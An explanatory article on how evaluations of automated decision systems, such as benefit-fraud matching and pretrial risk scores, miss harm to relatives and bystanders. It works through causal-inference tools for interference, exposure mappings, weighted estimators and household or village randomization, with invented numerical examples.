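# Measuring the harm AI decisions do to families and social networks

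## How a decision about one person harms others, and why evaluations miss it

An automated decision system is software that turns records about a person into a prediction, a flag or a decision. Welfare agencies use them to look for overpayments, child protection agencies to sort incoming reports, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial. Some use machine learning, but many are simple formulas or programs that compare two databases and list the disagreements. Such systems are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count in which over 60 percent of the US population lived where courts used risk assessment tools before trial.

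Evaluations of these systems nearly always measure only what happens to the person the decision is about. The decision can also change the lives of that person's partner, children, parents or neighbors. Measuring those effects is a problem in causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would have happened otherwise, and most of the tools for it come from outside AI.

### An invented household

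A mother who lives with her partner and two children receives $600 a month in benefits. A program compares the benefit agency's file with a payroll database, finds a job under her name and stops the payments. The job belongs to another woman with the same name. The children's grandmother, who lives elsewhere, lends the mother $200 a month until the agency corrects the mistake. The program uses no machine learning. The British tax authority stopped child benefit after a similar match using travel records.

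The mother is the *decision subject*, the person the system decides about. Her partner, the children and the grandmother are *bystanders*, people affected by a decision who are neither its subject nor the official who uses the system.

Each of them has *potential outcomes*, meaning what would happen to that person under a given set of decisions, whether or not it ever comes about. The grandmother has $1,000 to spend this month if her daughter's benefit continues and $800 if it stops. Only one of those figures will ever show up in a bank statement, and a researcher has to estimate the other. The $200 gap is a *spillover*, an effect of one person's treatment on another person's outcome. ("Treatment" is the statistician's word for whatever some people get and others do not, here the stopped benefit.)

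Suppose the grandmother also draws a benefit, and researchers have enrolled both women in a study of benefit stops. The grandmother's result depends on what the program did to her daughter. Statisticians call this *interference*, an idea that the review *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) traces to work by David Cox in 1958.

### The routes by which harm travels

Harm spreads most obviously through money, because households pool their income. When the mother loses $600, the household has less for rent and groceries, and the grandmother's $200 loan shifts part of the loss to another household. Pooling spreads a loss without necessarily adding to it. The loan covers $200 of the missing $600, so adding the two amounts would count that $200 twice. The total harm can still grow, because a late rent payment may lead to a fee or an eviction. In an eviction, all four people would lose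 their home because of a mistake about one of them.

Jailing someone can deprive children of a carer as well as an income. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) helps show where that loss would enter the decision. In its running example, a judge detains any defendant whose chance of committing a violent crime exceeds 25 percent. The threshold is the cost of detaining one person divided by the benefit of preventing one violent crime, so 25 percent means that society would detain four people to prevent one such crime. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm to a single parent's children adds 40 percent to the cost already counted. The threshold for single parents then rises to 35 percent, and a judge should release a single parent with a 30 percent risk while detaining a childless defendant with the same risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel give no such figures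 and say only that a policymaker might reasonably set two thresholds. But it follows that a more accurate risk score won't account for the harm to children, so whoever decides how to use the score has to include it.

Records link people who never dealt with the agency themselves. Applications for food stamps in the United States routinely ask for the names and Social Security numbers of household members, as The Journalist's Resource notes. Once a file ties the partner to the mother, an official who suspects her can open his claim too, or a model can use her flag to score him. Liu and colleagues describe predictions that are already used far beyond their original purpose, such as credit scores that inform hiring and pretrial risk scores that influence plea bargains. Those scores are still applied to the people they were made for, but with linked files, one person's score can also affect a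 decision about someone else.

Fear of a system can harm people it has no power over. Unusually good evidence of this comes from a simple data-matching system, Secure Communities, a US immigration program that ran from 2008 to 2014 and restarted in 2017. To find deportable immigrants, it checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested. By 2014 it had processed over 43 million sets of prints, with 2.2 million matches and more than 380,000 deportations. *Fear and the Safety Net* (Alsan and Yang, 2018) examines how the program affected Hispanic citizens, whom the government cannot deport. Because counties joined at different dates, the study could compare the change in benefit use among Hispanic households with the change among Black and white households in the same counties, and compare both with changes in counties that had not yet joined. It covers households whose head had not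 finished high school.

Food stamp use among the Hispanic citizen households fell by 2.1 percentage points, from a base of about 21 percent, so roughly one in ten households that would have claimed food stamps did not. Use of Supplemental Security Income, a federal program for people with low incomes, fell by 1.6 points, or about 30 percent.

Households that had claimed benefits before, and so knew how, also cut back, which suggests that the drop was not just a result of people hearing less about benefits as their neighbors stopped claiming. The drop almost disappeared in "sanctuary cities", which do not uniformly enforce federal requests to hold immigrants, and it was weaker where more of the Hispanic population was Puerto Rican or Cuban and faced little or no risk of deportation. Alsan and Yang infer from this pattern, with some support from opinion surveys and internet searches, that fear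 kept households away, but they did not ask the households themselves. It is hard to think of another explanation that fits. More recently, *Avoiding Public Programs Due to Immigration Concerns Associated with Worse Access* (UCLA Center for Health Policy Research, 2026) found that more low-income immigrant adults in California avoided public programs in 2025 because they feared for their own or a relative's immigration status. Those who stayed away had worse access to care and more trouble affording food and housing, but this is only an association, since people who are worse off may also be more afraid.

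A decision about one person also affects others because official attention is always scarce. If an investigator visits one family because of its score, another family does not get that visit. This may delay help for a child in danger, or spare a family that the visit would only have frightened. Liu and colleagues mention a digital health program that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial because the nonprofit behind it had few staff, and each extra patient slowed the help that reached the others. *Your Recourse, My Loss?* (2025) extends the point to people trying to reverse an automated refusal. Researchers usually work out the best advice for each applicant separately, but when a lender or agency can approve only so many, the applicants who follow the advice compete for the same places.

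### The no-interference assumption

Most studies of what a policy does begin by assuming all of this away. Write Z_i = 1 if the system stops person i's benefit and Z_i = 0 if it does not, and let Y_i be that person's outcome, say money left to spend. In a study of n people, Y_i could in principle depend on the whole list of decisions, Z_1 to Z_n. The no-interference assumption is that only the person's own entry matters:

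Y_i(Z_1, Z_2, …, Z_n) = Y_i(Z_i)

In words: change the treatment of everyone else in any way at all, and person i's outcome stays the same.

The assumption greatly reduces the number of potential outcomes to consider. If each of five claimants may or may not lose a benefit, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations of decisions, so each claimant has up to 32 potential outcomes, compared with two under the assumption. Without the assumption, "a relative was treated" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify which relative. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) gives the example of three students in one household, where the effect on the oldest may depend on whether the middle or the youngest student is treated.

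No interference is one half of Donald Rubin's "stable unit treatment value assumption" (SUTVA). The other half, as *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) explains, is that the treatment has no hidden variations. "Benefit stopped" would violate that half if some people lost one payment and others lost six. Spillovers concern only the no-interference half.

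Researchers often rely on the assumption without stating it. *What do randomized studies of housing mobility demonstrate?* (Sobel, 2006) pointed this out about experiments that helped poor families move to other neighborhoods, which many social scientists regarded as the most credible evidence on neighborhood effects. Sometimes the assumption is close enough to true. *10 Things to Know About Spillovers*, a guide from EGAP, a network of researchers who run field experiments, cites a study that found no spillovers from encouragements to vote among people in the same zip code. The assumption is much harder to believe for a benefit that feeds a family.

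However, the formula covers only the n people in the study. If the grandmother and the children are not among them, the assumption can hold even if the children eat less.

### Unmeasured bystanders and contaminated comparisons

An evaluation can therefore go wrong in two ways that people often confuse. It may have *unmeasured bystanders*, whose outcomes nobody recorded. Or it may have a *contaminated comparison*, in which the decisions also changed the outcomes of the people used as the baseline, so even the reported effect is wrong.

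In a hypothetical study, researchers draw 1,000 claimants from across a country, no two of them related or served by the same office. A lottery decides which of them lose their payments while the agency checks a match. Because the claimants are unconnected, those who keep their benefits are a sound baseline. The study correctly finds that a stop leaves people like the mother $400 worse off, after $200 in loans from relatives, but it does not measure the effect on those relatives.

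The researchers could instead enroll pairs of relatives who are both on benefits and toss a coin to decide which of the two loses $600. The other relative then lends that person $200. We assume that nobody outside the pair is affected and that the researchers record how much each person has left to spend.

| | If neither benefit stops | If one benefit stops | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative who loses the benefit | $1,000 | $600 | −$400 |
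| Relative who lends | $1,000 | $800 | −$200 |

These data include every bystander, but the ordinary calculation still understates the harm. It subtracts one group's average from the other's, $600 minus $800, and finds a loss of $200. The person whose benefit stopped actually lost $400, and the other person in the pair lost $200, for a combined loss of $600.

Contamination can also make the estimate of harm too high. This would happen if the stops kept the fraud office too busy to bother the other claimants, because the baseline would then look better than normal. EGAP warns that the direction of the error is generally very hard to guess in advance.

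Even a careful evaluator could easily underestimate how much Secure Communities harmed non-citizens. They might well compare non-citizens with Hispanic citizens in the same county, who live in similar communities and face no deportation. But those citizens' use of food stamps also fell, by 2.1 percentage points, and the comparison would have subtracted that loss from the estimated harm. Alsan and Yang instead studied the program's effect on those citizens and used a different comparison group.

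Fixing one of these faults does not fix the other, and may make it worse. Interviewing participants' relatives will not repair a bad baseline. Spacing participants far apart, which EGAP compares to leaving empty rows between plots in a crop trial, does protect the baseline, but a study built that way cannot estimate the spillovers that would naturally occur. Evaluators also have a legitimate reason for not measuring bystanders. Liu and colleagues ask where an evaluation should stop, and note that one that follows every knock-on effect becomes unmanageable. Still, including the people who live at the same address seems a modest first step.

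### Why the usual tests detect neither

An accuracy figure compares a prediction about a person with what later happened to that person, and leaves out everyone else. It does not even show whether the system helped or hurt the decision subject, which is the main complaint of *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The paper recommends estimating how outcomes differ with and without the decision, on average E[Y(1) − Y(0)]. This is an improvement, but Y(1) and Y(0) are both outcomes of the decision subject, under decisions about that subject alone. An evaluator could follow the advice fully and never learn that the mother has children. A perfect match would not have spared them either. If she had really held the job and already spent the wages, the program would have been right and the family would have had the same bad month. Some people will think that harm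 justified, but evaluators should still weigh it.

Comparing error rates by group also misses harm to relatives. The false positive rate is the share of people without the bad outcome whom the system flags anyway, and a common fairness test is whether this rate is equal across, say, racial groups. Take two groups of 1,000 such people, with 100 wrongly flagged in each. If everyone in the first group lives alone and everyone in the second supports three relatives, the rates are equal, but the errors affect no relatives in the first group and 300 in the second. Corbett-Davies and Goel admit that most of their own discussion of fairness measures "has ignored potential externalities and equilibrium effects".

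Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) go further in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*, arguing that such methods often protect only a system's users. In their example, the navigation app Waze could offer every driver a fair route and still fill a residential street with traffic, with no explicit way to hear from residents who do not use the app. *POTs* (2018), the longer paper on which theirs is based, argues similarly that Airbnb may treat hosts and guests evenly while changing rents for everyone nearby.

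An ordinary A/B test comes closer, because it assigns cases at random to the new system or the old one and compares their average outcomes. Randomization makes the two groups alike at the start, but it cannot stop them from affecting each other afterward, and the test records outcomes only for the people enrolled. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) examines a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which one judge saw a pretrial risk score for even-numbered cases and none for odd-numbered ones. A judge who values consistency might apply patterns learned from the scores to the odd-numbered cases, which would spoil those cases as a baseline. Such a judge might also ignore the scores because they come only half the time, and the trial would then miss the effect the score might have if the judge saw it every time.

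Researchers cannot detect this problem from the averages alone. In the example with pairs of relatives, the test estimates a loss of $200 whether it enrolls a hundred pairs or a hundred thousand, and the larger sample only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number. To detect the problem, researchers would need some pairs in which neither relative lost a benefit, but a coin toss within every pair never produces such a pair.

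## Defining and estimating effects when people affect one another

Tossing a coin for each person, instead of one for each pair, produces the households that the last design lacked. Suppose a program looks for overpaid benefits in households of two adults, both of them claimants. Independent tosses determine whether each adult is flagged, so on average a quarter of the households have no flag, half have one and a quarter have two. Each flag causes two months of hardship (not having enough money for food and rent) for the person flagged and one month for their partner. These figures are invented and are the same for every household, which makes it easy to check whether a method finds the right answer.

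### Cutting down 2ⁿ potential outcomes

Let z_i now record whether the program flags person i (1) or not (0). Without the no-interference assumption, that person's potential outcome depends on the whole list of flags:

Y_i(z_1, z_2, …, z_n)

Each extra person doubles the number of possible lists, since every list can continue with a 0 or a 1. The five claimants therefore had 32 potential outcomes each, and in a study of n people everyone has 2ⁿ (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025, *Causal Inference Under Network Interference*). With 40 people, each person has about 1.1 trillion potential outcomes, and researchers observe one of them.

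Enrolling more people makes this problem worse. Researchers can only average over people who received the same thing, and if any change in the list of who received what might matter, no two lists count as the same. Aronow and Samii (2013), in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, see no meaningful way to estimate the average effects of exposures defined this way. The analyst therefore has to judge how far interference extends.

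The most common assumption, called *partial interference*, is that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Formally, if two lists agree on everyone in person i's group, Y_i is the same under both. If households are the groups, each adult in the example has only four potential outcomes. With the person's own flag written first and the partner's second, these are Y(0,0) = 0, Y(1,0) = 2, Y(0,1) = 1 and Y(1,1) = 3 months.

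Larger groups require a further assumption, because each person in a group of ten still has 1,024 potential outcomes. Under *stratified interference*, only the number of other people with flags matters, not who they are, which reduces the 1,024 to 20. This is a strong assumption for a family in which one person earns most of the money, since a flag on that person may affect the others more than a flag on anyone else.

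Households may also be the wrong groups. If a grandmother who lives elsewhere lends money, people are no longer affected only by those in their own household, and researchers might then treat a whole town as one group. Fang and Forastiere (2025), in *Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects*, consider partial interference, the assumption that people affect only others in their group, a conservative choice for grouped data when nobody has measured the connections between people. But using wider groups leaves fewer groups to compare.

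An *exposure mapping* is a more general way to simplify. It is a rule, d_i, that reduces the whole list to the few facts assumed to matter for person i. In the example the rule could be "own flag, partner's flag", which gives four exposures: neither, own only, partner only, and both. The mapping is correct if any two lists with the same exposure give the same outcome:

Y_i(z) = Y_i(z′) whenever d_i(z) = d_i(z′)

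The no-interference assumption is the special case in which the rule keeps only the person's own flag. Exposure mappings remain a standard tool. *Design-based Estimation and Inference on Quantile Exposure Effect under General Interference* (2026) uses them to study quantiles, which can show what happens to the people who do worst, while most work in this area covers only averages.

Bhadra and Schweinberger use "spillover" only for the direct effect of one person's treatment on another person, and "contagion" for an effect that passes through the first person's outcome. If the mother's payment bought her partner's food, stopping it harms him directly, which is spillover. If losing the payment makes her ill and he gives up work to look after her, the harm to him is contagion. Data from a single point in time cannot establish contagion as a cause, because something unobserved could have affected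 both people. The distinction hardly matters for adding up harm, and "spillover" here covers both, but an agency deciding between faster repayments and better medical support would want to know how the harm reached him.

### Direct, spillover, total and overall effects

Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran gave the standard definitions in 2008. The definitions compare policies, and here a policy is the rate p at which the program flags people. Let Ȳ(1; p) be the average outcome for flagged people when the program flags others at rate p, Ȳ(0; p) the average for unflagged people, and Ȳ(p) the average for everyone. A flagged adult loses two months, plus one more with probability p, so Ȳ(1; p) = 2 + p. Similarly, Ȳ(0; p) = p and Ȳ(p) = 3p.

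The table compares three rates with a policy of flagging no one, so the comparison rate q is zero. All effects are in months of hardship.

| Effect | Definition | 10% flagged | 50% flagged | 100% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ȳ(1; p) − Ȳ(0; p) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spillover | Ȳ(0; p) − Ȳ(0; q) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | Ȳ(1; p) − Ȳ(0; q) | 2.1 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Overall | Ȳ(p) − Ȳ(q) | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3 |

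The total effect is the direct effect plus the spillover, or what a flagged person loses compared with living in a place without the program. The overall effect is the average loss per adult, flagged or not, and a legislature deciding whether to keep the program should probably look at it first. The two effects are equal when the flagging rate is 100 percent. When "the total effect" appears without a rate, it compares flagging everyone with flagging no one.

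*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* restates the four definitions for vaccination in a two-stage trial. The trial first sets a vaccination rate for each group, then randomly selects which members to vaccinate.

The direct effect stays at two months in every column only because the harms in this example simply add up. Suppose instead that two flags in one household leave it with no income, and each adult loses five months instead of three. The direct effect is then 2 + 2p months, which is 2.2 when the program flags one adult in ten and 4 when it flags everyone. Even a perfect measurement of the direct effect in a small pilot could therefore be a badly wrong estimate for the full program.

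### What the usual comparison finds

In the simpler case, where the harms add up and coin tosses decide who is flagged, an analyst who ignores households will compare flagged adults with unflagged ones. Half of each group has a flagged partner, so flagged adults lose 2.5 months on average, unflagged adults lose 0.5, and the difference is 2 months. But if everyone were flagged, each adult would lose 3 months. The comparison misses the month lost because of a partner's flag, since partners' flags raise both averages by the same half month.

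Two is still the right answer to a narrower question. Sävje, Aronow and Hudgens (2017), in *Average treatment effects in the presence of unknown interference*, call it the *expected average treatment effect*. Leave everyone else's flags as the lottery set them, switch one person's flag from off to on, and record the change in that person's outcome. Then average over all people and all possible results of the lottery:

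(1/n) Σ E[Y_i(1; Z_−i) − Y_i(0; Z_−i)]

Z_−i stands for everyone's flags except person i's. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) explains that when each person receives the treatment independently with the same probability, this effect equals the difference in expected outcomes between treated and untreated people.

Sävje and his coauthors prove that, in large samples, ordinary estimators come close to this effect even if nobody knows who affects whom, provided that the average amount of interference does not grow too fast with the sample size. They find this somewhat reassuring for the many voter turnout experiments that assumed no interference. Those experiments may still have estimated this effect even though voters in the same household influence each other, but their margins of error may be too narrow.

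A legislature that estimated the total harm by multiplying two months by the number of adults would miss one month per adult, a third of what those adults lose when the program flags everyone. A bigger trial would not help, because according to Sävje and colleagues, Basse and Airoldi have shown that no estimator reliably converges on the total effect under similar conditions. Estimating the missing month requires some knowledge of who affects whom, and a list of who lives together would be enough here.

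Suppose the household also has two children, who each lose half a month for every adult the program flags. If it flags both adults, each adult loses three months and each child loses one, so the household loses 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 8 months. The usual method gives two months per adult, for a total of 4. Two of the four missing months come from each adult's flag harming the other adult, which the contaminated comparison hides. The other two are losses to the children, bystanders whom the method doesn't measure.

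Comparing flagged with unflagged adults can miss the harm entirely when one person's flag depends on another's. Suppose the agency opens only one case per household, a coin toss decides which adult is flagged, and each flag makes both adults lose 1.5 months. The estimated difference is zero, although every household has lost 3 months in total.

In this design, the usual comparison misses even the direct effect of 1.5 months, because taking the flag away from one adult means giving it to the other. The comparison instead estimates what Sävje and colleagues call an *average distributional shift effect*, which combines the effect of a person's own flag with the effect of a change in the chance that other people have one. This estimate can even have the wrong sign. If a flag made the partner lose one month and its holder none, unflagged adults would lose more than flagged ones, and flags would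 appear to protect people from hardship.

### Weighting by the chance of exposure

With independent tosses, the analyst can find the total effect in the same data that gave the answer of 2, by grouping people by exposure instead of by their own flag. Adults in households with two flags lose 3 months and adults in households with none lose 0, so the total effect is 3 months.

Plain averages work here because every adult has the same one-in-four chance of each exposure. Usually, these chances differ from person to person. Someone with many relatives in a study is more likely to have a flagged relative than someone with one, and people with large families may differ in other ways too. Aronow and Samii correct for the unequal chances with an inverse-probability estimator, also called a Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

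1. Write down the lottery, meaning the probability of every possible list of flags.
2. Choose an exposure mapping.
3. For each person i and exposure d, add up the probabilities of all the lists that would give that person that exposure. The sum is π_i(d). If there are too many lists, run the lottery thousands of times on a computer and count how often each exposure comes up.
4. Take the people who actually received exposure d, and divide each one's outcome by π_i(d). Someone who had a one-in-sixteen chance of the exposure then stands in for sixteen people.
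5. Add up the results and divide by N, the number of people in the whole study: μ̂(d) = (1/N) Σ 1[D_i = d] · Y_i / π_i(d). The term 1[D_i = d] equals one for people who received exposure d and zero for everyone else.
6. Do the same for a second exposure, and subtract.

An example in which flags have no effect shows why the weights matter. Half of 3,200 adults live in two-adult homes and have one month of hardship each, flagged or not. The other half live in crowded four-adult homes and have four months each. The program decides whether to flag each adult by a coin toss. The table shows the expected numbers for the adults who were not flagged.

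| Exposure of unflagged adults | Two-adult homes | Four-adult homes | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flagged housemate | 400 (chance 1/4) | 100 (chance 1/16) | 1.6 months | 2.5 months |
| At least one flagged housemate | 400 (chance 1/4) | 700 (chance 7/16) | 2.9 months | 2.5 months |

A housemate's flag has no effect in this example. The plain averages make people with a flagged housemate look 1.3 months worse off only because people in crowded homes are poorer and also more likely to live with someone the program has flagged. In the first row, the weighted calculation multiplies the 400 outcomes of one month by 4 and the 100 outcomes of four months by 16, adds the results and divides by 3,200, which gives 2.5. The second row also comes to 2.5, so the estimated spillover is correctly zero.

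Aronow and Samii found the same kind of error in more realistic data. They took friendship networks from 144 American school classes and simulated treating a tenth of the students. The outcome was the number of after-school activities a student took part in, which averaged about two. They set the true effect of having a treated friend at a 25 percent increase, or roughly half an activity. The plain difference in averages overstated this effect by 0.42 activities, nearly doubling it, and its 95 percent confidence interval missed the true effect in all 500 runs. The weighted estimator showed no visible bias.

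Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable, though. One student in those networks had 39 friends, so the chance that the student would receive the treatment while none of the friends did was 0.00067. If that happened, the student would be weighted as about 1,500 people. A variant called the Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which introduces a slight bias but usually makes the estimate steadier. In the simulation, it cut the spread of the estimates for that exposure by about a third.

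A probability of zero is worse, because the weights require dividing by it. If a design flags exactly one adult in every household, no one ever has the exposure "neither" or "both", so no weighting can estimate outcomes under those exposures.

### When the exposure mapping is wrong

Few researchers can be sure that their mapping includes everyone who matters. Suppose each household trades small loans and childcare with the one next door, and each adult loses an additional quarter of a month for every flag next door. The analyst does not know this and still uses a mapping that includes only an adult's own flag and their partner's. An adult in a household with two flags may now lose 3, 3.25 or 3.5 months, depending on whether there are zero, one or two flags next door.

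The neighbors have one flag on average, whatever happens in this household. Adults with the exposure "both" therefore lose 3.25 months on average and adults with the exposure "neither" lose 0.25, so the estimate is again 3. If the program flagged everyone, each adult would lose 3.5 months.

Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, argues that the 3 is still meaningful. An exposure mapping has two jobs, he says, which researchers tend to run together. It names the comparison they care about, and it asserts that nothing else affects the outcome. Someone studying how a vaccine prevents infection within households needs the mapping for the first job, and need not believe that households never infect each other. Sävje therefore defines the outcome under an exposure as an average over everything the mapping leaves out:

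ȳ_i(d) = E[Y_i(Z) | D_i = d]

The *expected exposure effect* is the average of ȳ_i(a) − ȳ_i(b) over all people. In the example, it compares flagging both adults with flagging neither, while the program flags half of the neighbors. The weighted estimator is unbiased for this quantity no matter how wrong the mapping is, as long as everyone has some chance of each exposure.

Unbiased estimates can still be far off in any one study. They converge on the true effect as the study grows only if the errors caused by the mapping are weakly related across people. Effects between next-door neighbors don't prevent this, because each household has different neighbors. Sävje's example of strongly related errors is a vaccine trial so large that the lottery determines whether the population reaches herd immunity, which changes everyone's risk at once. A benefit program might have the same problem if the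 appeals office could handle a certain number of flags but fell months behind when there were more. Everyone's hardship would rise together, and enrolling more claimants who depend on the same office would not make the estimate more reliable.

Auerbach, Auerbach and Tabord-Meehan (2024), in *Exposure effects are not automatically useful for policymaking*, accept the mathematics but doubt that such estimates can guide a decision. In their example, a police department assigns extra officers to city blocks at random and wants to know how many crimes one more officer prevents across the city. That total includes the effects on all the other blocks as well as the officer's own, because some of the crime may move.

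An analyst who is wrong about which blocks affect one another can get the sign of an effect wrong. Suppose an extra officer prevents two crimes on the assigned block and half a crime on each of two adjacent blocks, but pushes one crime onto each of four blocks farther away. Crime in the city rises by one (−2 − 1 + 4 = 1). An analyst who assumed the effects stop at adjacent blocks would report that the officer prevented three crimes. Auerbach and colleagues prove that the estimated spillover can take essentially any sign or size when there is no restriction on how the assumed neighbors relate to the real ones.

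They allow two exceptions. A wrong mapping can still provide evidence that spillovers exist, and if every spillover has the same sign, the estimate will have that sign too. The second exception may well apply to lost income within a household, since a partner seems unlikely to gain from it. It would not apply to an investigator's time, because visiting one family may spare another family a visit.

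Xu and Forastiere (2026), in *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference*, agree with the critics that the gap between the estimate and the true spillover is bias. This bias can arise because researchers leave out people who matter, such as the neighbors, or because they include the right people but summarize their treatments badly, for example by recording whether any relative has a flag when the number of flags matters. Xu and Forastiere avoid the summary by using estimators that require only a generous guess at who could matter, such as everyone in a village. They estimate how a person's outcome would change if people at a given distance in the network were more likely to receive the treatment.

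The disagreement is mostly about what the estimate is for. An evaluator who writes "three months, with half of the neighbors flagged" is reporting a true result. But measuring harm requires the effect of the whole program, and for that purpose the critics have the better argument. Multiplying the three months by the number of adults would leave out half a month for each adult, and the omission would not be visible in the calculation.

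### When the people treated are not the people measured

The two children in the example fit none of the four definitions neatly. No program flags a child, so there is no direct effect on children and no group of flagged children to compare with the rest. Statisticians use the term *bipartite interference* when one set of units receives the treatment and a different set has the outcomes.

Much of the work on it concerns air pollution. Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, study scrubbers, which remove sulfur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. The plants get the scrubbers, while the health effects appear in communities that may be far downwind. The exposure of community i is a weighted sum over all J plants:

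Ā_i = (1/J) Σ H_ij A_j

A_j is 1 if plant j has a scrubber, and H_ij measures how strongly pollution from plant j reaches community i.

The formula applies to families if A_j records whether the program flagged parent j and H_ij measures how much child i depends on that parent. For a child who depends equally on two parents, J is 2 and both weights are 1, so Ā is 0, ½ or 1. In the example, a child loses Ā months. A child who gets three quarters of her support from her mother and the rest from a father who lives elsewhere could have weights of 1.5 and 0.5.

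If the agency tosses a coin for each parent to decide whether to flag them, a quarter of the children have no flagged parent, half have one and a quarter have two. Researchers can compare the children with no flagged parent to those with two and find the missing month per child. If the agency flags exactly one parent in every household, every child has the same exposure and researchers have no groups to compare.

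The weights are the hard part. Kim and colleagues derive theirs mainly from wind patterns, but there is no equivalent source for families. A benefit file may list the adults at an address, but it can easily miss the father who pays support from another town or the grandmother who lends money. Wrong weights make the exposure mapping wrong, which causes the same problems as any other error in the mapping.

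Kim and colleagues also assume that the effect of exposure is linear. For parents, this would mean that flagging both does twice the harm of flagging one, which is doubtful if the second flag takes away the family's last income. With only two parents, researchers can avoid the assumption by estimating the three groups (neither, one or both parents flagged) separately.

Researchers can average over families of different sizes in more than one way, and the choice can change the answer. Fang, Airoldi and Forastiere (2026), in *Inward and Outward Spillover Effects of One Unit's Treatment on Network Neighbors*, define an *outward* effect, which averages over the people who send spillovers, and an *inward* effect, which averages over the people who receive them. They study networks in which the same people can both send and receive spillovers, but the arithmetic also works for parents and children.

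Suppose one flagged parent has a single child, who loses three months, and another has three children, who lose one month each. The average effect on a child is 3 months for the first parent and 1 month for the second, so the outward effect, which averages over parents, is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 months. The inward effect averages over the four children and is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5 months.

The inward effect is the harm a child can expect, and an agency could use the outward effect to see which parents' flags do the most harm per child. But Fang and colleagues define both as averages over a person's neighbors, so neither gives the harm per flag. The children lose six months in total to the two flags, or three months per flag. An agency that multiplied its number of flags by the outward effect would count only four of those six months, and by the inward effect only three.

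## Experiments that randomize households, villages and districts

Researchers who expect people to affect one another can use *cluster randomization*, in which they randomly select whole households, villages or districts rather than individuals and treat everyone in the selected groups.

In the invented program that flags adults for overpaid benefits, each flag causes two months of hardship for the person flagged and one month for their partner. Suppose a lottery flags both adults in half of the households and nobody in the other half. Adults in the first half have 3 months of hardship on average and adults in the second have none, so the total effect is 3 months. The same comparison gave 2 months when the lottery ran person by person. Randomizing by household gives the total effect without weights or a list of who affects whom, provided that households do not affect each other.

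It cannot show how much of the 3 months comes from a person's own flag and how much from their partner's. The averages would be the same if two months came from the person's own flag and one from the partner's, or the other way round. An agency deciding whether to compensate the partners of people it wrongly flagged would need to know the split.

### A second lottery inside the household

*Two-stage randomization* separates the direct effect from the spillover. A first lottery sets the share of each group to treat, and a second picks the people. In the example, the first lottery could pick half of the households, and a coin toss could then flag one adult in each. Flagged adults lose 2 months, their partners lose 1, and adults in the other households lose none. The direct effect is therefore 2 months and the spillover is 1, both measured against adults in the other households.

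But no household in this design has both adults flagged. Researchers would also have to flag both adults in some households to find out whether the harm from two flags equals the sum of the harms from each flag alone, as it does in the example.

The School District of Philadelphia took part in a trial of this kind during the 2014–15 school year. Some parents received five mailings about how many days of school their child had missed. In households with several eligible children, one lottery determined whether the household got the mailings and another determined which child they were about. Guillaume Basse and Avi Feller, in *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference*, reanalyzed the 3,876 households with at least two eligible children, of which 2,568 got the mailings. The child named in the mailings missed about 1.2 fewer days than children in households that got none.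 That child's siblings, whom the mailings did not mention, missed about 0.7 fewer.

Comparing the named children with their own siblings would have produced an estimated effect of half a day, less than half the true one. Counting the spillover also lowers the cost of an extra day at school from around $5 to around $3, because with about 2.2 eligible children per household, each set of mailings added 1.2 days for the named child and roughly 0.8 for siblings. *Conditional randomization tests of causal effects with interference between units* (2017) applies a different statistical method to the same households and also finds a sibling effect nearly as large as the effect on the named child.

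Even this trial left some bystanders unmeasured, because it excluded siblings who did not meet the criteria for the mailings. It also relies on the assumption that households do not affect each other, which fails if friends skip school together. Basse and Feller accept this assumption as an approximation because they expect effects within a household to be far larger. That seems reasonable for school attendance but would be harder to defend for money.

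### What randomizing groups costs in precision

Households in one village share employers, harvests and food prices, so a second household from the same village tells researchers less than one from somewhere else. Let ρ, the *intraclass correlation*, be the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between villages instead of within them. If σ² is the variance of one household's outcome, the average over m households in a village has variance

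(σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in brackets is the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering increases the variance compared with a study of unrelated households. The 1 comes from each household's own variation, and (m − 1)ρ comes from what it shares with the m − 1 other households in its cluster.

With 20 households per village and a within-village correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. A study of 4,000 households in 200 villages then provides as much information as about 2,050 independent households, and its margins of error are about 40 percent wider than if all 4,000 were independent.

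Interviewing more people in the same villages adds little precision. With 100 households in each of 200 villages and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so the 20,000 households give about as much precision as 3,360 sampled independently. That equivalent stays below 4,000 (200 divided by 0.05) however many households researchers enroll in those villages. Money for more interviews is usually better spent on adding villages.

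Analysts who ignore clustering within households get confidence intervals that are too narrow. Basse and Feller simulated two-stage trials with four people per household and calculated 95 percent confidence intervals as if everyone's outcomes were independent. The intervals for the spillover onto untreated household members, which is the effect that matters here, contained the true value only about 87 percent of the time. The intervals for the effect on the treated person contained it 93 percent of the time or more.

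### Cash that reached the neighbors

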